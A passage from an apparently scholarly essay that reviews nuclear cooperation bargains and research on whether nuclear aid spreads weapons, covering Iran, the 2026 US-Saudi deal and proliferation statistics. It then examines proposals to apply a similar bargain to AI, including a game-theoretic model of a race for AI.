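Iran suspended cooperation, then let inspectors back into undamaged sites, starting with the Russian-built power station at Bushehr that August. A September agreement in Cairo was meant to restore wider access. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding full compliance, and Iran told the agency the same day that the Cairo agreement was over, according to the IAEA (2026).

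War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. In June the two sides agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting. American officials said Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two sides did not reach a fuller deal within the 60 days allowed, which ended in August. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such step in twenty years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

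By late November the talks had stalled over the uranium. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the board that his inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran had still not let them into the bombed sites, and the four Western powers complained that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half. The bombing damaged the enrichment plants more than any agreement had, but it left the outside world knowing less about the uranium stockpile, which matters most.

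### What each side could walk away from

| Bargain | Terms | Checks | Leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Two reactors and fuel oil for a plutonium freeze | IAEA at the frozen sites | Threat of force; energy shortage | Freeze lasted eight years; test in 2006 |
| India, 2008 | Access to foreign fuel and reactors for opening civilian plants | IAEA at plants India listed | Fuel shortage, weakened by America's wish for a partner | More reactors inspected; arsenal untouched |
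| Emirates, 2009 | American cooperation for renouncing fuel-making | All declared material, plus the Additional Protocol | American technology and approval | Four reactors, no fuel-making |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief for limits on enrichment | Additional Protocol and extra monitoring | Sanctions backed by all the major powers | Limits held until after the American withdrawal |

The Emirates made the broadest promise, and it was the only one of the four that had not begun making fuel or bomb material. It is much easier to forgo a plant than to close one, which is a reason to make such offers early. But four famous cases can't prove a rule, and the Emirates also had money and an American alliance that North Korea and Iran lacked.

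### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia, like the Emirates in 2009, has no power reactor. For more than a decade it refused the "gold standard" pledge to give up fuel-making, and its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia announced a nuclear cooperation agreement without the pledge. It went to Congress in late August, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicts that it will take effect later that month. The Democrats who take over Congress in January could still hinder it.

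The agreement does not permit enrichment now, but it sets out how enrichment could be allowed later. The two governments will first conduct a two-year joint study. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host enrichment up to 5 per cent, and after a second study up to 20 per cent, more than five times the limit that Iran accepted in 2015. The United States has no duty to supply the technology. According to press reports, if the study concludes against enrichment, the Saudis would wait ten years and then be free to pursue it on their own. Two confidential letters may settle questions like these.

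The inspection terms are just as unusual. Saudi Arabia will not adopt the Additional Protocol. The IAEA will carry out extra inspections only at places involved in the American cooperation, with as little as two hours' notice if its staff are already on site. These inspections would not cover a uranium mine that the Saudis ran alone, and inspectors would apparently have no right to demand entry to an undeclared site, which is the gap Iraq exposed in 1991.

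Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, defends part of the administration's case. Only two of the 26 American agreements in force meet the gold standard, so the Saudi deal is not unusual in falling short, and the study may only postpone a decision. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor. Menton finds it harder to justify dropping the Additional Protocol, which every American partner except Argentina and Brazil has adopted. Those two countries inspect each other under a regional system.

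A day after the signing, Trump announced that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, which would mean recognising Israel. The text contains no such condition, and the Saudis have not publicly accepted it. Washington may have found another use for the offer, but it would have had more leverage before signing.

The Saudi terms could become a precedent for other countries. The Emirates may now ask for better terms, and Washington has already opened the way to enrichment in South Korea. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, point to a contradiction with Iran policy, since the administration has used force against enrichment there while tolerating its spread elsewhere. Iranian negotiators will probably cite the Saudi terms in response.

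### What Russia did to the American terms

In the 1950s the United States worried that countries it refused to supply would turn to Moscow, and by the 2010s Moscow was often the better supplier. Russia's state company, Rosatom, can negotiate the reactor, the loan and decades of fuel in one deal. It agreed to build, own and pay for Turkey's first nuclear power station. In 2015 Russia agreed to lend Egypt up to $25 billion for its first station, although Egypt had not adopted the Additional Protocol.

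American firms have had little to offer in response. Nephew and Bowen point out that the latest two reactors built in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than twice the planned time and money, and that a similar project in South Carolina stopped after $9 billion had been spent. Foreign customers must also deal with several American agencies and accept less generous loans. Saudi Arabia sought bids for its first two large reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, but not from any American company.

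A customer with such alternatives has less reason to accept extra conditions. Jordan, which would not renounce enrichment, picked Rosatom in 2013. That project collapsed in 2018 over its financing, but the offer had already given Jordan a reason to refuse Washington. Nephew (2026), in *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia*, thinks money probably explains much of the Russian and Chinese success and treats strict American conditions as a complicating factor. He served as an American envoy on Iran and has no obvious interest in playing down the conditions.

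The United States tried to solve the problem by getting every supplier to set the same conditions. In 2004 President Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group make the Additional Protocol a condition of all nuclear supply and stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. The members would not agree. In 2011 they adopted a narrower, non-binding guideline that buyers of fuel-making technology should have the protocol or an equivalent regional system. If the Saudi agreement leads to an American-built enrichment plant, it would put the United States at odds with the guideline it had pushed for.

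Competition explains the weaker American terms on reactors much better than it explains the concession on enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied the Saudis with enrichment technology, and Menton sees little sign that either wants to export it. Rosatom makes money by selling fuel for the life of a reactor, so a customer's enrichment plant would compete with it. Russia planned to sell Iran a centrifuge plant alongside the Bushehr reactor, but President Yeltsin dropped the plan in 1995 after the United States objected. Russia later agreed to supply Bushehr's fuel and take back the spent rods, which is close to what advocates of the gold standard want, but without a formal renunciation of fuel-making.

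The United States would find that arrangement hard to copy because it has little commercial enrichment capacity left, and American law will bar imports of Russian fuel after 2028. Countries asked to give up enrichment permanently would rely on a supplier that is itself short of enriched uranium.

### Updating the bargain

Nephew and Bowen still consider the NPT bargain sensible. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and they stress that none has developed nuclear weapons while a member. This is true of finished weapons, but North Korea had separated its first plutonium and begun enrichment work before it left. They object to the conditions Washington has added, some of which they call "symbolically important" but of little practical value. They want the United States to invest in reactors it can sell and to revise its laws and policies while keeping the core principles, so that buyers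 still take its views on proliferation seriously.

Nephew's 2026 article applies similar thinking to Saudi Arabia. He would match inspections to what a country builds. If the Saudis did not enrich uranium, the United States could accept less than the Additional Protocol and "black-box" the reactors, so that Saudi Arabia got the electricity while American suppliers kept the technical details hidden. If the Saudis insisted on enriching, they would have to accept the protocol or a regional inspectorate of comparable strength.

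This gives the buyer a choice between knowledge and privacy, which it may accept more readily than a permanent renunciation. But fewer inspections would leave a country freer to work in secret elsewhere, as Iraq did, and hiding the workings of an imported reactor would not prevent that. The Arms Control Association also doubts that a black box around an enrichment plant would last. Technical details could leak through the joint study or the Saudi regulator, and the government could seize the plant after a quarrel. Kissinger made much the same objection to shared reprocessing plants in the 1970s. Nephew agrees that centrifuges need stricter treatment than reactors, because a country that owns centrifuges could use them to make bomb material at once.

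## Did nuclear aid cause proliferation? The studies since 2009

Nephew's argument for treating centrifuges more strictly than reactors assumes that some kinds of nuclear aid do much more than others to spread the bomb. Case histories can't test that assumption very well, because some case can be found to support almost any view. India received nuclear aid and went on to test a nuclear device, while many other countries took American reactors and never tried to build a weapon.

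Since 2009 several political scientists have used statistics to study the question. They typically list every country in every year, record what nuclear help each one had received, and check whether countries with more help were more likely to start or finish a weapons programme. Their answers conflict, largely because they counted different kinds of help.

### Aid as temptation

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann made the broadest case against nuclear aid. He argued that even ordinary civilian help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, makes a weapons programme more likely, and that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". Most critics had worried about exports of fuel-making plants.

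Fuhrmann built on the older idea of technological momentum. People who learn to run a reactor also learn to handle radioactive materials, work with unusual metals and predict how neutrons behave, and a bomb project needs all of these skills. A government that already employs such people has some of the expertise it needs for a weapon, so it may take less provocation for it to pursue one. He therefore expected aid to affect both whether a government tries for a bomb and whether its engineers succeed in building one.

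To test this, Fuhrmann used the same collection of more than 2,000 agreements as in his study of suppliers. In his 2008 thesis, which contains an earlier version of the test, he followed each country from 1950 until the year it started a weapons programme and estimated how its accumulated agreements affected its chance of starting one. He then did the same for acquiring a bomb, and repeated both tests with an alternative set of dates.

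Countries that had received more nuclear aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb. The link was strongest for countries that also faced a security threat, which makes sense, since a country without enemies has little use for a bomb. But governments start weapons programmes so rarely that even a large increase in the odds would leave most recipients of aid without one.

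South Africa and North Korea are two of Fuhrmann's best examples. South Africa began work on uranium enrichment and peaceful explosives in the 1960s with American help, and turned to weapons in the 1970s once its scientists had made progress. South African policymakers attributed this to a "technological can-do mentality". Fuhrmann adds in a footnote that the government also felt isolated and feared the Cuban troops in neighbouring Angola. The Soviet Union trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and finished a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. In the 1980s the North Koreans built a larger reactor there themselves, and plutonium from it went into the bomb they tested in 2006.

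Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal a year later (*Correspondence*, 2010), and the dispute has continued since. One weakness is that Fuhrmann counts signed agreements, so an agreement that led to nothing could count as much as one that led to a nuclear industry. More than twenty of the countries in his data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor.

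### Who asks for help

A larger problem is that suppliers did not hand out aid at random. Governments that want a bomb have a strong reason to ask for nuclear help, and Fuhrmann himself found that they were more likely to get it. If governments sought agreements because they already wanted a bomb, agreements and proliferation would be correlated even if the agreements had no effect.

Fuhrmann's method partly deals with this. He drops a country from his data once its weapons programme begins, so aid it receives afterwards cannot count as a cause of its decision. But this works only if the starting date is right, and governments seldom announce it. Both Fuhrmann and his main critic drew on lists by the political scientist Christopher Way, who treats a country as pursuing a bomb once it takes an important step such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. A government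 may have wanted the option of a bomb for years before doing anything a historian could date. Any reactor it ordered in those years will then appear to have encouraged the weapons programme, even though the government ordered it with a bomb in mind.

Security threats can also make nuclear aid appear to cause proliferation when it doesn't. Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies. These countries are often in dangerous regions and would have had more reason than most to want a bomb even without aid. Researchers try to account for this by recording each country's rivalries, recent conflicts and alliances, but these are crude measures of how frightened a government is.

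Selection can also make aid look safer than it is. If suppliers refuse the riskiest customers, the countries that get reactors will be unusually peaceful. Nicholas Miller examined this possibility for power reactors in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). The clearest attempts he found to block them were against Libya and Iran, which had both already started weapons programmes, and only the attempt against Libya succeeded. He thinks such refusals were too rare to explain his results, but accepts that only assigning reactors to countries at random could rule the problem out.

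### Aid with fuel-making

Matthew Kroenig counted far fewer transfers than Fuhrmann because he looked only at sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design. In work published in 2009 and 2010, including the book *Exporting the Bomb*, he identified six suppliers and twelve recipients, and found that the recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The assistance lowered the barriers that stop most countries, chiefly the difficulty of making bomb material. France gave Israel this kind of help, and China went further for Pakistan, supplying the technology to make bomb material and, in the early 1980s, enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs.

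That result fits the history well, but it rests on twelve countries, so a few successes such as Israel and Pakistan strongly affect it. It is also weak evidence about civilian aid in general. A government that accepts a bomb design has usually already decided to build a bomb, and the supplier often knows it, as France did at Dimona. Kroenig's evidence better explains why some determined countries succeeded than why they wanted a bomb.

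Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied whether proliferation resulted from a form of aid that was supposed to be safe, the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. The IAEA sends experts, equipment and training to member states for projects that the states propose, many of them in medicine or farming. Some concern the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel. Their model covers 1972 to 2000 and separates fuel-cycle projects from the rest.

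They found that countries receiving fuel-cycle help from the IAEA were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, while other IAEA projects made no clear difference. When they put IAEA help and bilateral aid into the same model, the link between bilateral aid and seeking weapons was no longer statistically significant, meaning it could be due to chance. That weakens Fuhrmann's claim that all aid is dangerous, since fuel-cycle aid may account for much of the effect he found.

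The programme's vetting of projects was weak. Pakistan, for example, received IAEA help with uranium. The 1977 ban on help with making nuclear fuel left a gap, because a country that wants to make bomb material must first find and process uranium, and a project limited to those steps can look harmless.

Selection bias matters at least as much here as in Fuhrmann's study. A government that wants a bomb will ask for help with uranium before help with cancer treatment, so its requests may reflect an ambition it already had. The finding is useful to suppliers either way. If fuel-cycle aid helps create weapons programmes, suppliers should withhold it, and if it only attracts governments that already have them, a request for it is a warning that such a programme may exist.

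### Power programmes and the bomb

Miller asked a question closer to the one governments face when they consider selling a power station. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme only if it had a power reactor running or under construction, so research reactors and unused agreements did not count.

He found 28 countries that had such a programme between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. That count is somewhat high, because seven of the countries, including Ukraine and Kazakhstan, inherited their reactors at independence, and four, including Austria and the Philippines, never got a reactor working. Still, some of the 17 that built and ran their own had dangerous neighbours, and Japan and Finland could have found many reasons to want a bomb.

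Miller then looked at the 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor went into service. Ten of them had a power programme during the effort, but only five had started one before they sought weapons: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Iran's place in this group is doubtful, because work on its Bushehr power station had already stopped when the country began seeking a bomb during its war with Iraq. Of the five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars still argue about whether it wanted nuclear weapons at all.

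| What Miller measured | With a power programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, counting reactors running or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only running reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
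| American intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking a bomb in which the United States imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

In the top row, the yearly chance is higher with nuclear power, at 0.51 per cent compared with 0.2 per cent. Over thirty years, those add up to about 14 per cent and 6 per cent. When only running reactors are counted, the chance is lower with nuclear power, and neither difference is statistically significant.

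Countries with power programmes also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, and then for alliances, rivalries and form of government. In seven of his nine models, a power programme was associated with a lower chance of seeking a bomb, but none of these results was statistically significant, nor were those in the other two models. In one of those two, which adjusted for wealth and industry, a power programme was associated with 40 per cent higher odds of seeking a bomb, and an industrial economy with odds more than seven times as high.

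Multiplying Miller's yearly rates by the number of observations behind them gives only 15 new weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. Four began in countries with a reactor running or under construction, and one of those four countries had a reactor running. When Miller removed Iran, the link in his simplest model shrank by about a quarter and was no longer close to statistically significant. With so few events, his models can't distinguish a 40 per cent increase from either no increase or a doubling. The results do count against the old expectation that power stations would spread the bomb almost automatically, because a very large effect should have shown up in more of his models.

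The classification of North Korea alone can change the comparison substantially. Miller did not count the power reactors from the 1994 deal, whose construction stopped in 2003, as an energy programme. If he had, the share of weapons programmes that produced a bomb would be half in countries with nuclear energy and less than a third in the others. With another scholar's list of weapons programmes, the gap is small however North Korea is classified.

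### What a supplier can see and threaten

Miller explains his results by arguing that power programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Countries with power reactors deal constantly with foreign firms, admit inspectors and have large sites that satellites can photograph. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that sought nuclear weapons. The analysts underestimated a country's progress about half the time when it had no power programme, and much less often when it had one.

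But American assessments were not much more accurate for countries with power programmes. Subtracting the overestimates and underestimates leaves a little over a third of assessments correct for countries with a programme and exactly a third for those without one. Analysts seem to have been more suspicious of countries with programmes, and often too suspicious. Both kinds of error became less common once a reactor was running. Governments may have declassified some assessments more readily than others, so the sample may not be typical.

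Suspicion can be useful, because a government that underestimates a weapons programme will probably not try to stop it. In 1983 the CIA could not identify a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and judged that an Iraqi bomb in the 1990s would depend on getting a substantial reactor from abroad. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq was turning to secret enrichment. In North Korea, American intelligence noticed the new Yongbyon reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, and did not realise until 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium.

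A nuclear power programme also makes a country more vulnerable to foreign pressure. In 2017, 31 countries were running nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most operators depended on imports. In 1977, most Taiwanese officials discussing American demands said they had to give in, because nuclear power would soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada added to the pressure on South Korea by threatening to withhold power reactors unless Seoul gave up its planned reprocessing plant. Miller acknowledges that American military protection was also a factor in both cases.

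Sweden is the most interesting of his cases because its government designed its energy programme in the late 1940s to make plutonium for bombs as a by-product. But its early reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. A reprocessing plant would not have paid for itself as a civilian project until 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that reactors burning American enriched uranium would be cheaper, and the United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage this choice. These reactors made plutonium less suited to bombs and were subject to American inspection. Sweden had other reasons to give up on the bomb, but by then it could hardly pursue one without wrecking its electricity plans.

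The same leverage did not stop the four countries that acquired nuclear weapons while they had power programmes. The United States did not threaten France. South Africa was already under pressure over apartheid, so its leaders doubted that giving up the bomb would end the sanctions. Washington penalised India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but then relented, with India over the Tarapur power plant and with Pakistan because of the war in Afghanistan. Miller concludes that preventing nuclear energy programmes from leading to weapons depends heavily on costly sanctions, or at least the threat of them.

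### When aid got in the way

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree about whether aid leads governments towards the bomb, but both assume that it makes them more capable of building one. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, questions that assumption, complaining that most writers on nuclear aid assume recipients absorb whatever suppliers give. Researchers on technology transfer gave up that idea long ago, because much practical knowledge comes only from doing the work, and poorly run organisations often learn little more than how to operate the machines they buy.

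Other scholars' statistics lend Hymans some support. He reports that Philipp Bleek's models supported neither Kroenig's nor Fuhrmann's findings, and in some, countries with more civilian aid were less likely to get the bomb. Bleek did not believe that last result and suspected that he had left something out. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously, pointing to many recipients' limited ability to absorb the aid.

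Hymans adds that nuclear aid can also lead a country to lose scientists. Foreign fellowships let talented people build reputations abroad, and Western laboratories can offer them jobs. Joining a secret weapons project would mean years of work that they can't publish and that most of their foreign colleagues disapprove of. Some leave, and others stay but feel freer to criticise their bosses because they could leave.

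He tested the idea on communist Yugoslavia, which should have been able to turn aid into a bomb because it had a growing economy, a large army and help from both sides in the Cold War. In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to build it a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade, and to hand over ownership of the fuel. The United States gave it a small research reactor in 1960 and equipment for extracting plutonium. Norwegian engineers taught reprocessing from 1962, and in 1966 the staff at Vinča separated their first small quantities of plutonium. By 1981 Yugoslavia ranked seventh in the world for total technical help received from the IAEA.

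By the rule of thumb used for CIRUS, the Vinča reactor could have made enough plutonium for a bomb in about three years at full power. In 1974 President Tito ordered a nuclear weapons project, although Yugoslavia had joined the NPT. The project ended in 1987 without producing a weapon.

Yugoslavia's scientists had been leaving for two decades. Dragoljub Jovanović, one of the country's two senior physicists who had worked at Marie Curie's institute in Paris, fell out with the head of Vinča and advised his best students to get out while they were young. In the mid-1950s several of them, including his son, used Western scholarships to begin careers in North America. Yugoslavia left the European physics laboratory CERN in 1961, mainly over money but partly because some Yugoslavs there did not want to come home. Most of the 440 scientists who trained abroad in the 1950s did return. Some were first-rate,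 but others, by Hymans's account, came back because they could not make a career in the West. The physicist Črtomir Zupančič half-joked that the regime should employ returning scientists only if they could show a job offer from a respectable foreign institution.

Hymans thinks bad management was the main cause of Yugoslavia's failure to build a bomb, and that aid made it worse by giving unhappy scientists somewhere to go. He does not claim that Yugoslavia would have succeeded without aid. One case can't show how often this happens. He expects the effect to be weak in very large countries such as India and China, which can lose many scientists and still have enough. Scientists who leave also sometimes return, as A.Q. Khan did to Pakistan.

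Yugoslavia is also a reason to be cautious about the data. Miller, following Way, lists it among the 28 countries that never pursued a bomb, because Way classes its activities as merely exploring the idea. Yet four datasets record at least fifteen years of weapons-related work there. Reclassifying Yugoslavia would take one country off Miller's list but would not add to his five cases in which nuclear power came first, because Yugoslavia began building its power station in 1975, a year after Tito's order.

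### Bombs without aid

Denying aid would prevent proliferation only if countries needed it, and R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many did not. According to Miller, Kemp found that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges without a reactor and with almost no signs that outsiders could detect. Most countries that developed centrifuges by themselves went unnoticed at the time.

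The record of attempts is more mixed. Zentner, Coles and Talbert (2005), whose survey Fuhrmann used in his thesis, counted 18 countries that had shown an interest in centrifuges. About half had succeeded, nearly all on their own, and most of those were large or wealthy industrial countries. China bought the technology, and Pakistan and later Iran relied on Khan. Libya also had help from Khan's network but never got a working plant.

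So Kemp is probably right that a capable state could do it alone, but outside help has still mattered to weaker ones. A supplier cannot close this route by refusing to sell a power station. Refusing may even make the route more attractive, since a country without a nuclear power programme has fewer foreign engineers and inspectors to hide from and no nuclear electricity to lose. For this reason, Miller warns that preventing a country from starting a power programme is "no panacea".

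### Which aid, and on whose terms

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right about South Africa, which shows how much their disagreement depends on what they count. American help with nuclear research came before the South African weapons programme, which supports Fuhrmann's argument. Construction of the country's first power reactor began after the weapons programme had started, so Miller counts it as a country where nuclear energy did not come first.

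Miller suggests an explanation that would reconcile the wider findings. Research reactors, fellowships and small IAEA projects give a government knowledge, but losing them would hardly hurt it. A power industry also gives it knowledge, but makes it vulnerable to the threat of a cutoff that could leave cities short of electricity. If he is right, a modest package of training and laboratory equipment could be riskier for the supplier than a much larger one built around a power station with imported fuel. The larger package raises p, the chance that the recipient keeps its commitments, and much of it is of little use for a bomb unless the country can also make or reprocess fuel.

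The type of aid therefore matters more than the amount. The evidence linking aid to proliferation is strongest for help with fuel-making, where it includes Kroenig's study of transfers, Brown and Kaplow's study of IAEA projects, and the cases of Israel and Pakistan. It is weaker for training, because the link Fuhrmann found may partly reflect which governments asked for help, and Yugoslavia shows that training can lead scientists to leave a programme as well as supply it with them. The evidence is weakest for power reactors with imported fuel, although Miller's numbers are too small to rule out some added risk.

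Nuclear power programmes can also leave countries close to a bomb. Of the 21 countries that had developed fuel-making facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, 15 had power programmes. Miller thinks several of them, including Japan and Germany, did not go on to build weapons in large part because they feared exposure and sanctions. If that fear faded, they might no longer hold back.

A supplier's leverage also depends on being hard to replace. The United States dominated the market when it used fuel to press Taiwan, but by 2017 only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were American exports. Other scholars whom Miller cites argue that competition leads suppliers to loosen their export conditions in a "race to the bottom." Miller notes that China had become more careful since joining the NPT in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and that Russia had long taken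 back spent fuel from the reactors it supplied. But he was less sure that either would press customers as hard as Washington had.

Miller advised the United States to win back customers by no longer demanding the "gold standard" promise to give up fuel-making, and to discourage enrichment through quieter diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia follows the first half of that advice. The second half relies on pressure from outside the nuclear trade, such as the threat of losing American finance, aid or military protection. He cites Iran, where sanctions led to the 2015 deal largely because Washington had persuaded or coerced other countries into joining them.

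## The nuclear bargain as a model for AI, 2019–2025

Scholars were still debating the effects of nuclear aid when people working on AI began proposing a similar bargain for AI. They all wanted the leading countries to offer AI's benefits in return for something, but they disagreed about what.

### AI for Peace and the calls for an agency

Patrick Roberts, a RAND political scientist who had worked on the NPT at the State Department, made an early proposal in December 2019, after a US commission on AI and national security asked for ideas. *AI for Peace* (Roberts 2019) suggested that the United States promise AI for peaceful uses such as farming and medicine to countries that agreed to take part in global controls. The controls mainly concerned weapons. Roberts wanted humans to stay responsible for military attacks and to be able to switch off a system that became a threat.

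Roberts did not think the NPT's rules would work for AI, because AI code was already too widespread to ban its possession or transfer. Under his proposal, recipient countries would therefore give up certain uses of AI but keep the technology. That is a smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear fuel production, but compliance is harder to check, and he conceded that an inspection system would take time to emerge. He thought the Pentagon was the natural leader for the programme, though it seems poorly suited to winning over states that distrust American power.

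Calls for an international AI agency multiplied in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites several, from three leaders of OpenAI, the researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, the Elders (a group of former world leaders) and the UN Secretary-General. The IAEA was a common comparison.

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, assigned the IAEA's two jobs to separate bodies. One would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Another, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lacked it. Their precedents include Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, the IAEA's fuel bank, and the international authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted in 1946. They also suggested that countries could receive the collaborative's AI as a reward for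 joining a regime that tightened regulation or restricted military AI, though they called this use of the collaborative speculative.

They also saw that the collaborative might spread the dangers it was meant to control. It would need powerful systems to be worth joining, and powerful general-purpose systems are easy to misuse. For example, a model that can find and fix security holes in a power grid can also find holes for attackers to exploit. Ho and colleagues suggested excluding states that were likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Nuclear suppliers relied on similar judgements, and they considered Iran acceptable under the Shah.

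### Chips for Peace and the democracies' offer

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, linked the offer to control of hardware in *Chips for Peace*, which proposed a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep chips and large-scale cloud computing from outsiders who might undercut the rules. The benefits would compensate members, especially poorer ones, for regulating and for helping to restrict others. The benefits would also have to compete with Chinese aid that came with fewer conditions.

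O'Keefe wanted recipients to help design the offer, choosing from subsidised access to models, computing capacity for running them, help with adapting them, training and cash. He acknowledged that many in poorer countries feel the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises, so he expected the new offer would have to be generous. But he also recognised that generosity carries a risk, because a member could collect chips and model weights and then leave. He wrote that the benefits must empower recipients and withstand their defection, and he left open how to achieve both. This problem was never solved under the NPT either, since North Korea left the treaty with the plutonium and skills it had acquired as a member.

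In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more openly political proposal. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, partly by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to secure military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei called this offer "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'". He hoped that even the adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the benefits than continuing to compete.

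Eisenhower had invited the Soviet Union to contribute to his pool of nuclear material from the start. Under Amodei's proposal, adversaries would join last, after giving up the competition, an arrangement closer to the Baruch Plan that Stalin rejected. Amodei also asked for political alignment, which nuclear aid seldom secured.

The threat to withhold benefits may not be credible either. Earlier in the essay, Amodei writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the developing one. A country that expects to receive new medicines anyway has less reason to change its foreign policy to get them. He could avoid the contradiction by proposing to share medicine with everyone and attach conditions only to other benefits, but that would make the reward smaller.

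The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the whole strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests. He reported that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Non-aligned governments that suspect that these are its aims will want more in return for joining.

By July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had extended the nuclear model to include a proposed treaty as well as a proposed agency. Its stated aim of promoting AI's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world" repeats the IAEA's statute almost word for word.

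### When a leader gains by sharing

These proposals barely address why the leader would keep sharing once it had what it wanted. Stafford and Trager (2022) had already studied that problem in *The IAEA Solution*, using a mathematical model of a race between two states.

In the model, a leader and a laggard build up "basic" AI knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period a state can give up 1 unit of payoff to do research, which produces a discovery with probability ν. Research also has a probability φ of causing an accident that lowers both states' payoffs by λ. Each advance at the frontier has a probability θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period, and the loser loses κ.

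Basic knowledge is valuable in the meantime. A discovery gives a state α per period if only that state has it, and α/2 if both states do. Sharing a discovery therefore lowers the leader's payoff by α/2 in every later period and raises the laggard's by the same amount.

Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it shares one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant, but it never shares the final breakthrough. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes permanently. The leader is sure to win, and the laggard gains knowledge without doing the research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

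Whether both sides want this deal depends on the size of the gap. Stafford and Trager give an example in which ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. The expected loss from accidents in one state's research is 0.25 per period, and each state discounts the future by 5 per cent per period.

| Gap between them | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would rather race | Would share | Race |
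| 2 discoveries | Accepts | Shares | Deal holds |
| 3 or more | Accepts | Would stop sharing | Race |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. At larger gaps, the leader has to weigh sharing against a resumed race. In the example, each discovery it shares lowers its payoff by 0.45 in every later period, or 9 in total after discounting. If it stops sharing, the laggard goes back to research. When the laggard has no hope of winning, this would lower the leader's payoff by only about 6.7, because the laggard would have accidents and would learn slightly faster on its own. So the leader shares only if it has a real fear of losing.

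The distant laggard keeps researching because research benefits it even when it has no chance of winning. Each period of research lowers its payoff by 1.25, including its own losses from accidents, and brings an expected gain of about 3.4. Stafford and Trager call the need for a middling gap the Goldilocks effect. If basic AI is worth less, a distant laggard may drop out on its own, or the leader may share just to avoid accidents. If basic AI is worth much more, both states race regardless of the gap.

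The model's most surprising result is that higher stakes can make the deal easier. In the example, if the loser of the race loses 1 per period instead of 4, no gap between leader and laggard supports a deal. The laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader has too little to lose from a race to keep sharing.

### Why not just pay?

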